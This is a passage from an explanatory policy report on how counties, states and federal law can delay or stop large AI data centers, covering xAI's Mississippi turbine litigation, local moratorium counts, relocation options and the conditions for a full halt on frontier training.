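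*DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, warned that the government's theory could soon reach the federal appeals court and the Supreme Court. If a higher court accepted it, residents could lose citizen suits whenever an administration wanted a data center to keep running.

On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air plan, that the NAACP may sue, and that such suits are constitutional, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. The NAACP still has to prove its factual claims, which a judge assumes to be true when ruling on a motion to dismiss. But xAI has lost its main legal defense unless Brown or a higher court reverses the ruling.

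MDEQ responded that it was not a party to the case and that the ruling did not bind it, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. That is correct, but if Brown eventually orders xAI to stop running unpermitted turbines, a letter from MDEQ will not excuse the company from obeying.

Opponents challenged the permanent plant's permit before the board that had granted it, and the board affirmed its decision in November, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (2026). The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* remarked that the regulator had "ruled in favor of itself" after two days of testimony.

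xAI agreed with MDEQ to remove 69 temporary turbines from its Southaven facility by 2027 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The company said full removal would take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*), and it had shut down 11 turbines by the end of August (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*). MDEQ later let some of the others run for five months beyond the original 12 months because the permanent plant was late.

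### What on-site power avoids and what it still needs

A campus with its own turbines can start running before the grid can supply it. A request for a large grid connection can take more than four years to process, while Colossus 2 reached 946 MW about ten months after its first turbines arrived. The owner also avoids large-load tariffs such as AEP Ohio's while it takes no grid power. Texas's grid pause may also have exempted data centers that never connect.

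The owner needs a lot of gas instead. If turbines burn 10,000 British thermal units of fuel per kilowatt-hour, a reasonable figure for small ones, generating 1 GW takes about 230 million cubic feet of gas a day. Only a site near a large pipeline can get that much. FERC regulates interstate pipelines, so a county that opposes the data center usually cannot stop the pipeline company from delivering gas.

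Turbines are also hard to buy. The Vanguard USA cites an Oak Ridge report that says the wait for some large turbines is more than five years. xAI avoided that wait by renting smaller ones from Solaris, and SpaceX has begun making turbine blades, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. Few developers could do the same, so turbine supply may limit this strategy more than permits do.

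xAI reduced the need for land approvals by reusing industrial property. Its Southaven turbines stand at a former Duke Energy power plant, and it is converting a warehouse nearby into a $20 billion data center called MACROHARDRR. Even a conversion needs some permits, though. MDEQ found in July 2026 that MZX Tech had started building on about 30 acres in Southaven without the permits that control polluted runoff from construction sites.

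The maximum penalty for that violation is $25,000 a day. SpaceX told investors that the total could reach $6.1 million. That is about 0.03 percent of the planned cost of MACROHARDRR, so a company in a hurry could treat the fine as an ordinary expense.

xAI used on-site power partly as a stopgap until it could get power from the grid. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, reported that Musk expects the new TVA connection to provide almost a gigawatt, although TVA has not confirmed the amount. xAI plans two more buildings, which would expand the campus from 1.2 GW to 1.7 GW.

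SpaceX plans to use on-site power again at its Starbase data center in South Texas, where it has applied to run 35 gas turbines with a capacity of 748 MW. The city commission will consider a development agreement and tax incentives on 9 December, according to TechRadar's *SpaceX plans massive $24 billion gas-powered Texas data center*. Most of Starbase's voters work for SpaceX, so the city is unlikely to refuse.

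### Who could have said no, and when

The Shelby County Health Department had the only real local veto over the first Colossus, but it needed to act in the summer of 2024 for that veto to work. If it had required permits before the turbines ran, xAI would have had only about 50 MW of grid power until the larger supply arrived. That would have kept the cluster small for months, but probably not permanently, because TVA's board approved 150 MW that November and the county later permitted 15 turbines.

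Nobody in Memphis had comparable power over Colossus 2, because the city and county could not regulate turbines in Mississippi, even though the pollution crosses the state line. MDEQ, a Mississippi state agency, had its best opportunity to intervene when Mayo asked about the turbines in the last week of July 2025. Federal law gives regulators up to a year to decide on a complete application for a major air permit. A year's delay would have covered the whole period in which Colossus 2 grew to 946 MW, though xAI might have found power elsewhere. MDEQ would probably still have granted the permit, as the state did for the permanent plant.

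Brown could have had a similar effect by granting the injunction in May 2026, when the campus apparently depended on its turbines. An order now would do less damage if the grid can supply almost a gigawatt. She can also impose civil penalties of up to $124,426 for each day of violation. A year of penalties at that rate would total about $45 million, or 0.13 percent of Colossus 2's estimated construction cost. She could raise the total by counting several violations a day, but xAI has already been able to use the computers.

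## How refused projects go elsewhere, and what a full stop would take

xAI put its turbines in Mississippi to power computers in Tennessee, and other developers can also cross a boundary when one government refuses them or takes too long. About 300 American localities had adopted pauses on data centers by September 2026. A frontier developer needs only a handful of sites, though, and can look for them in other states, on federal land or abroad.

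### How many localities have paused data centers

Published 2026 counts of data center moratoriums range from 54 to 632. The highest comes from GatherGov, which sells monitoring of local government meetings. Adhikari (2026) explains in *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* that the company searched the records of more than 9,000 cities and counties and used an AI model to sort the discussions by stage. In 232 of the 632 places, officials had only ordered a study or legal review. Another 120 had formally introduced a moratorium, 270 had adopted one and 25 had extended one. These figures add up to 647, so some places probably appear in two groups. About 295 places, fewer than half, had adopted or extended a moratorium.

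That is close to the June count in The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom*, which includes permanent bans. The National League of Cities found only 76 places that had attempted a moratorium or ban, most of them successfully. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* notes that the league's list is not exhaustive and cites a Georgia Tech tracker with almost 40 approved moratoriums in Georgia alone.

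Georgia's 40 moratoriums also cast doubt on the lowest national count, the 54 that S&P Global (2026) attributes to a July report by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported in early August that most states had at least one local pause. Georgia's 40 plus one in each of 25 other states would already make 65.

Bommarito (2026), in *Moratorium Nation*, counted 222 moratoriums in April, 148 of them in force, but his total covers solar farms, wind farms, batteries and cryptocurrency mining as well as data centers.

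Even 295 is only about 3 percent of the places GatherGov monitors, and some of the 295 had no project to stop. Escondido, California, adopted a 45-day pause with no applications pending. Johnson County, Iowa, adopted a one-year moratorium in 2025 although developers had shown no real interest in building there, according to Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*. Most pauses last 6 to 18 months, and some places, such as Social Circle, Georgia, let them lapse after writing permanent rules. A count of moratoriums is therefore a better measure of public opposition than of lost computing capacity.

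### Canceled and delayed projects

Heatmap's data service recorded at least 25 canceled projects in 2025 and nearly 100 that faced some opposition. Introl's *The $64 Billion Backlash*, a vendor's blog post, gives the same number of cancellations for 2025, up from six in 2024 and two in 2023.

Totals in dollars look much larger, partly because they combine blocked projects with delayed ones. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows local opposition, found that at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion were "blocked or delayed" in the first quarter of 2026, according to the University of Florida. Adhikari cites a Yahoo Finance headline that described all of them as "successfully blocked". Introl's earlier total of $64 billion was $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. If the 2026 figure divides the same way, about $37 billion of projects were blocked and the rest were delayed.

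Most projects in the 2026 figure were probably not frontier campuses. The average one was worth about $1.7 billion, a twentieth of the estimated cost of Colossus 2, though announced prices often leave out the chips, so the gap in size may be smaller.

A project that faced local opposition may have been canceled for other reasons. Its developer may have lost a tenant or learned that the grid connection would take five years, then blamed the opposition because that was easier. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy*, calls power the biggest roadblock to AI construction. In the town of Tonawanda, New York, a 300 MW application was on hold because of a backlog at the grid operator. A researcher would need each project's connection date, equipment orders and tenant to separate the causes, and utilities and developers usually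 keep that information confidential.

AEP Ohio's queue shrank by more than 24 GW once developers had to prove they had sites and commit money. The $130 billion of projects that local opposition blocked or delayed nationwide in that quarter would come to about 11 GW at the cost per megawatt of Related Digital's Saline campus, announced at $16 billion for 1,383 MW, or 3.4 GW at that of Colossus 2 with its chips. One utility's financial terms thus removed at least twice as much proposed load as local opposition blocked or delayed, although much of the Ohio load was speculative.

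Local opposition has ended some large projects. Prince William County, Virginia, rezoned land for a huge data center corridor called the Digital Gateway, and residents and the American Battlefield Trust sued. In March 2026 a state appeals court upheld a ruling that voided the rezoning, and the two developers, QTS and Compass, gave up. The county had spent more than $1.7 million defending the project. In Wisconsin, opposition led to the cancellation of a $12 billion campus, according to the Atlantic Council.

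### Another county or another state

Robert Montejo, a lawyer for data center developers, told S&P Global that broad moratoriums can lead them to "shift projects to competing jurisdictions". The competing jurisdiction can be very close. When San Marcos, Texas, banned data centers throughout the city in June 2026, developers had proposed none in the city but at least two just outside it, in parts of Hays County where nobody has zoning power.

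Where counties can zone, a neighboring county is a less reliable alternative because local governments copy each other's moratoriums. Adhikari found that the records of 88 localities refer directly to another place's moratorium. In Georgia, 45 places have adopted, introduced or begun studying a pause, and Florida went from almost none to 37 within months. A developer refused in one of these clusters may have to leave the region, which is harder for a company serving local customers than for one training a model.

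The main drawback of moving a project is usually delay. A place in a utility's queue belongs to a particular site, so a developer who changes counties may have to restart the process of getting a connection, which takes years. Large developers can reduce this risk by securing several sites at once, as Related Digital did in Michigan.

### State laws that override or protect local bans

States have often overridden local zoning to get more housing built. Reason's *Federalism Will Save the Data Centers* (2026) argues that they are unlikely to do the same for data centers, because governors who once welcomed the industry are now restricting it. Texas may be an exception, since state legislators moved to limit city bans on data centers in industrial zones after San Marcos acted.

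South Dakota's legislature, by contrast, considered a statewide moratorium and then passed a law that lets local governments ban or regulate data centers, according to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*. A similar law in Texas would have answered RCM Hill's strongest argument, that Hill County had no power to impose a pause, but not the takings claim.

A bill in Congress, the Local Control Protection Act, would restrict companies' ability to sue municipalities that reject data centers, according to Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026). The bill, backed by Representative Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania, would also deny federal tax incentives to developers who don't file a binding community benefit agreement. It could protect local budgets from lawsuits like RCM Hill's, but Congress cannot abolish the constitutional duty to pay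 for a taking.

Reason cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a model for a law in the other direction. The act lets local governments decide where cell towers go but does not let them prohibit wireless service altogether. Local governments must decide applications within a reasonable time and give written reasons for a refusal, and they cannot refuse a tower because of radio emissions that meet federal limits. A similar law for data centers could forbid countywide bans and long pauses while letting a county reject a particular parcel.

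### Federal land

A developer on federal land can avoid most local zoning but not state pollution law. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock Co.* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit for a mine in a national forest. But the Court assumed that federal law displaced state land-use planning there, so a county probably could not stop a federally approved campus by refusing to rezone the site.

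Some military bases are federal enclaves, where Congress has exclusive authority and most newer state laws do not apply. But the Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act require facilities there to comply with state pollution rules, so a private plant with gas turbines still needs an air permit. A campus that buys grid power normally depends on a state-regulated utility, and one that pumps its own water in the West usually needs a state water right. If the government sells the land, it becomes private property and local zoning applies again.

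In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, ordering agencies to offer federal land to qualifying projects that add more than 100 MW of demand. He also ordered faster environmental reviews, according to *Key Considerations for Data Center Development* (Tyndall, Cowie-Haskell and colleagues, 2026). The Energy Department had already named 16 candidate sites that April, according to the AI Now Institute's *Restrict Data Centers on Federal Land*. The institute opposes giving technology companies any of this land because it sees no clear public benefit.

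Several projects have followed. Brookfield is pursuing a large campus at a nuclear enrichment facility in Kentucky, and Carlyle and CyrusOne are developing data centers on Army property in Texas and Utah, according to TechRadar's *Public lands belong in public hands*. The Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management approved its first data center, on 76 acres in Nevada that it had set aside for solar power. The 5 Calls campaign page *Ban AI Data Centers on Public Lands* says residents learned of the change only afterwards.

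Representative Maxine Dexter's H.R. 11002 would forbid the government to develop, sell or transfer Forest Service and Interior Department land for data centers or their supporting infrastructure without authorization from Congress. Land that a developer used in violation of the ban could return to public ownership. The bill would cover sites like the one in Nevada but not the Energy Department and Army sites, where developers are planning most of the large projects that TechRadar lists.

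Rep. Rashida Tlaib's rival bill would avoid this gap by permanently banning large AI data centers on all federal land, including military bases, and removing any already there, according to her office's *Rep. Tlaib introduces a bill to ban AI data centers* (2026). KSL's *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* reports that Oregon's senators tried to add a ban on public-land data centers to a permitting bill in November, but the Republican majority prevented a vote. Both House bills will lapse in January unless the current Congress passes them.

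### The federal permitting law

President Trump signed the permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, on 3 December 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. The Senate had passed it 62–33 and the House 249–176. It speeds up federal environmental reviews of power plants, pipelines and transmission lines. It also gives opponents less time to sue, limits who can sue and makes it harder for courts to halt construction (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*).

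News reports on the act describe no override of local zoning, so its effect on refused projects will be mostly indirect. New pipelines and transmission lines would give more places enough power for a gigawatt campus, so developers would have more alternatives to a county that refuses. FERC can also authorize some interstate transmission lines under the act, so a state that opposes one may no longer be able to stop it.

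Large data centers will have to pay more in return. FERC must set financial protections covering those above 20 MW, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) cites an estimate from Senator Martin Heinrich's office that large data centers could contribute $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, about $35 billion more than under current policy. That averages $5.5 billion a year across the whole industry, which is unlikely to deter a company that spends several times that on one campus.

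Blum notes that the act also creates a program to offer local governments technical advice on data centers. That could help a place like Saline Township, which would have needed to hire experts to defend its refusal in court.

### Another country

President Trump urged senators to pass the bill, warning that "China will take any Data Center that we don't want", The Standard reported in *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*. An American company would have trouble moving a refused project to China, because it would have to put its most valuable software under a rival government's control and Washington restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.

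Moving to a friendly country is more realistic. OpenAI announced a 1 GW Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi in 2025, before most American moratoriums existed, so developers had reasons to build abroad even without local opposition. A county can't control this, but the federal government can limit it through export licenses. S&P Global reported in May 2026 that one bill would bar AI chip exports to countries without protections similar to those in the bill. That would close off many foreign sites, except to developers that buy their chips from non-American suppliers.

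### Several smaller sites, or new chips in old buildings

A developer can also spread one training run over several linked sites. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10 GW run across 23 sites would need about 435 MW per site on average. That is well above the 25 MW caps in Ohio, so a developer would still need many places without a cap. Staying below 25 MW at every site would take more than 400 sites.

The sites need less fiber capacity if they synchronize their copies of the model less often. In *DiLoCo* (2023), researchers at Google DeepMind trained language models on eight groups of chips that exchanged updates once every 500 steps, and the results were as good as with constant exchange. Those models were tiny by frontier standards, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on the largest runs.

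A developer refused a new site may find it simplest to upgrade an existing one. Local moratoriums mostly stop new buildings, and replacing the chips in an existing building often needs only electrical and mechanical permits, which Nashville's moratorium did not cover. A county can sometimes treat a major refit as an expansion, particularly if denser chips require a new cooling plant. A limit in megawatts would still not restrict how many calculations the chips perform with that power.

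If each year's new chips did 40 percent more calculations per unit of electricity than the previous year's, a campus that replaced all its chips after three years would have 2.7 times its original computing power without drawing more power. A company can also move chips from serving users and running experiments to one large training run.

### If 99 percent of counties refused

The United States has about 3,140 counties. If 99 percent of them refused every data center, about 31 would remain. At one gigawatt each, they could host 31 GW, about as much as the data center growth that PJM forecasts across its region between 2024 and 2030. Epoch AI's 10 GW training run would need only 23 of them.

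But most counties could not serve a gigawatt campus. If one in ten has the necessary land, transmission lines and gas supply, 314 counties are suitable, and a 99 percent refusal rate would leave about three. That would be enough for one frontier developer, but several developers might bid for the same land and power.

Even a small chance of approval in each county could also make it likely that at least one stays open. If each of the 314 counties independently had a 99 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refused would be about 4 percent (0.99^314). If each had a 99.9 percent chance, it would be about 73 percent.

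Real counties copy their neighbors instead of deciding independently, so a wave of refusals could close a whole region at once. But a county that stayed open would face less competition for the tax revenue, and a developer with few other options could offer it far more than Related Digital paid in Michigan. Counting only counties also misses some possible sites, because a city inside a refusing county may control its own zoning, and federal land may be available.

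### What a delay costs

Epoch AI estimates that the computing used for the largest training runs grows by a factor of four to five a year over the long run. At the top of that range, a developer whose entire program stops for *t* years falls behind the trend by a factor of 5<sup>*t*</sup>, which is about 2.2 for a six-month stop.

| Length of delay | Example | Factor by which training falls behind |
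|---|---|---|
| 23 days | Hill County's moratorium | 1.1 |
| 6 months | | 2.2 |
| 1 year | A common length for a local pause | 5 |
| 28 months | AEP Ohio's freeze | 43 |

None of the pauses in the table set a developer back this much, because each left other sites open. A company with five equal campuses would lose 20 percent of its computing power if a county delayed one of them. At fivefold annual growth, that would put the company about seven weeks behind.

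Permits also control only part of the growth. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, growing about 2.3-fold a year. The rest of the fivefold annual increase has to come from better chips, longer runs or linking several sites. If the supply of power alone stopped growing for six months, the factor would be about 1.5 instead of 2.2.

After the six-month delay, the developer can resume building and eventually do a training run of the same size. The delay would matter most if governments or safety researchers used it to prepare for more capable models, or if a competitor used it to take the lead.

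### Conditions for a full stop

To stop frontier training altogether, restrictions would have to cover every place that could host a large cluster, including federal land. Foreign countries would have to adopt similar rules or be denied the chips. Any power limit would also have to apply to the combined use of linked sites, or developers could split a run among buildings that are each just under it.

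To stop projects entirely, local moratoria would have to last much longer than they usually do. A gigawatt campus takes 1 to 3.6 years to build, so a developer can use a one-year moratorium to order equipment and prepare its next application. Even with extensions, California's emergency moratoria end after about two years.

A full stop would also require existing sites to stop training. A halt on new buildings would limit how fast frontier runs grow, but companies could keep training more capable models in the buildings they have. If a campus with 1 GW of computing runs 500,000 chips, and each averages 10<sup>15</sup> useful calculations a second, it can complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in about 2.3 days, or one 43 times larger in 100 days. The three largest campuses in Epoch AI's ranking together have more than 3 GW.

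The restrictions would also have to cover on-site power, or a developer denied a grid connection could run the cluster on its own turbines.

A national law could meet more of these conditions than any number of county votes. H.R. 9442, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would halt construction of new data centers until lawmakers enact AI safeguards. The halt would apply nationwide and have no fixed end date, but existing campuses could keep running.

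### The case for local restraint, and the objection that building only moves

Local restraint can succeed locally even if the developer goes elsewhere, because a county that refuses a campus avoids its noise and its demand for water. Tucson's refusal also led Beale to choose a cooling system that needs far less water. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Route Fifty that communities are best placed to weigh these tradeoffs. Aton adds that a patchwork of local rules makes projects slower and more expensive, since companies have to deal with hundreds of governments at once.

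The usual objection to using local permits as a restraint is that developers will build where the rules are weaker. The best evidence for this is xAI's turbines in Mississippi, along with developers' shift in Texas to land outside the cities. People living near those sites bear the pollution and noise that another community had the power to refuse.

That objection is weaker when restrictions spread across a whole region, or when the next community copies the terms that the first one won. Brookings argues that a moratorium works only if officials use the time to gather data and work with companies and residents. Logan County, Colorado, did something close to this when it moved to adopt permanent rules so it could lift its pause. The next county a developer approaches could start from those rules instead of negotiating from scratch.

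Relocation is a more serious problem for the risks of the models themselves, because local refusals reduce those risks only if they delay or shrink the training run. Moving to a state with weaker oversight could even increase the risks if the refusing state would have required safety tests. But most American rules on frontier models apply to the developer and do not change when it picks a different county.
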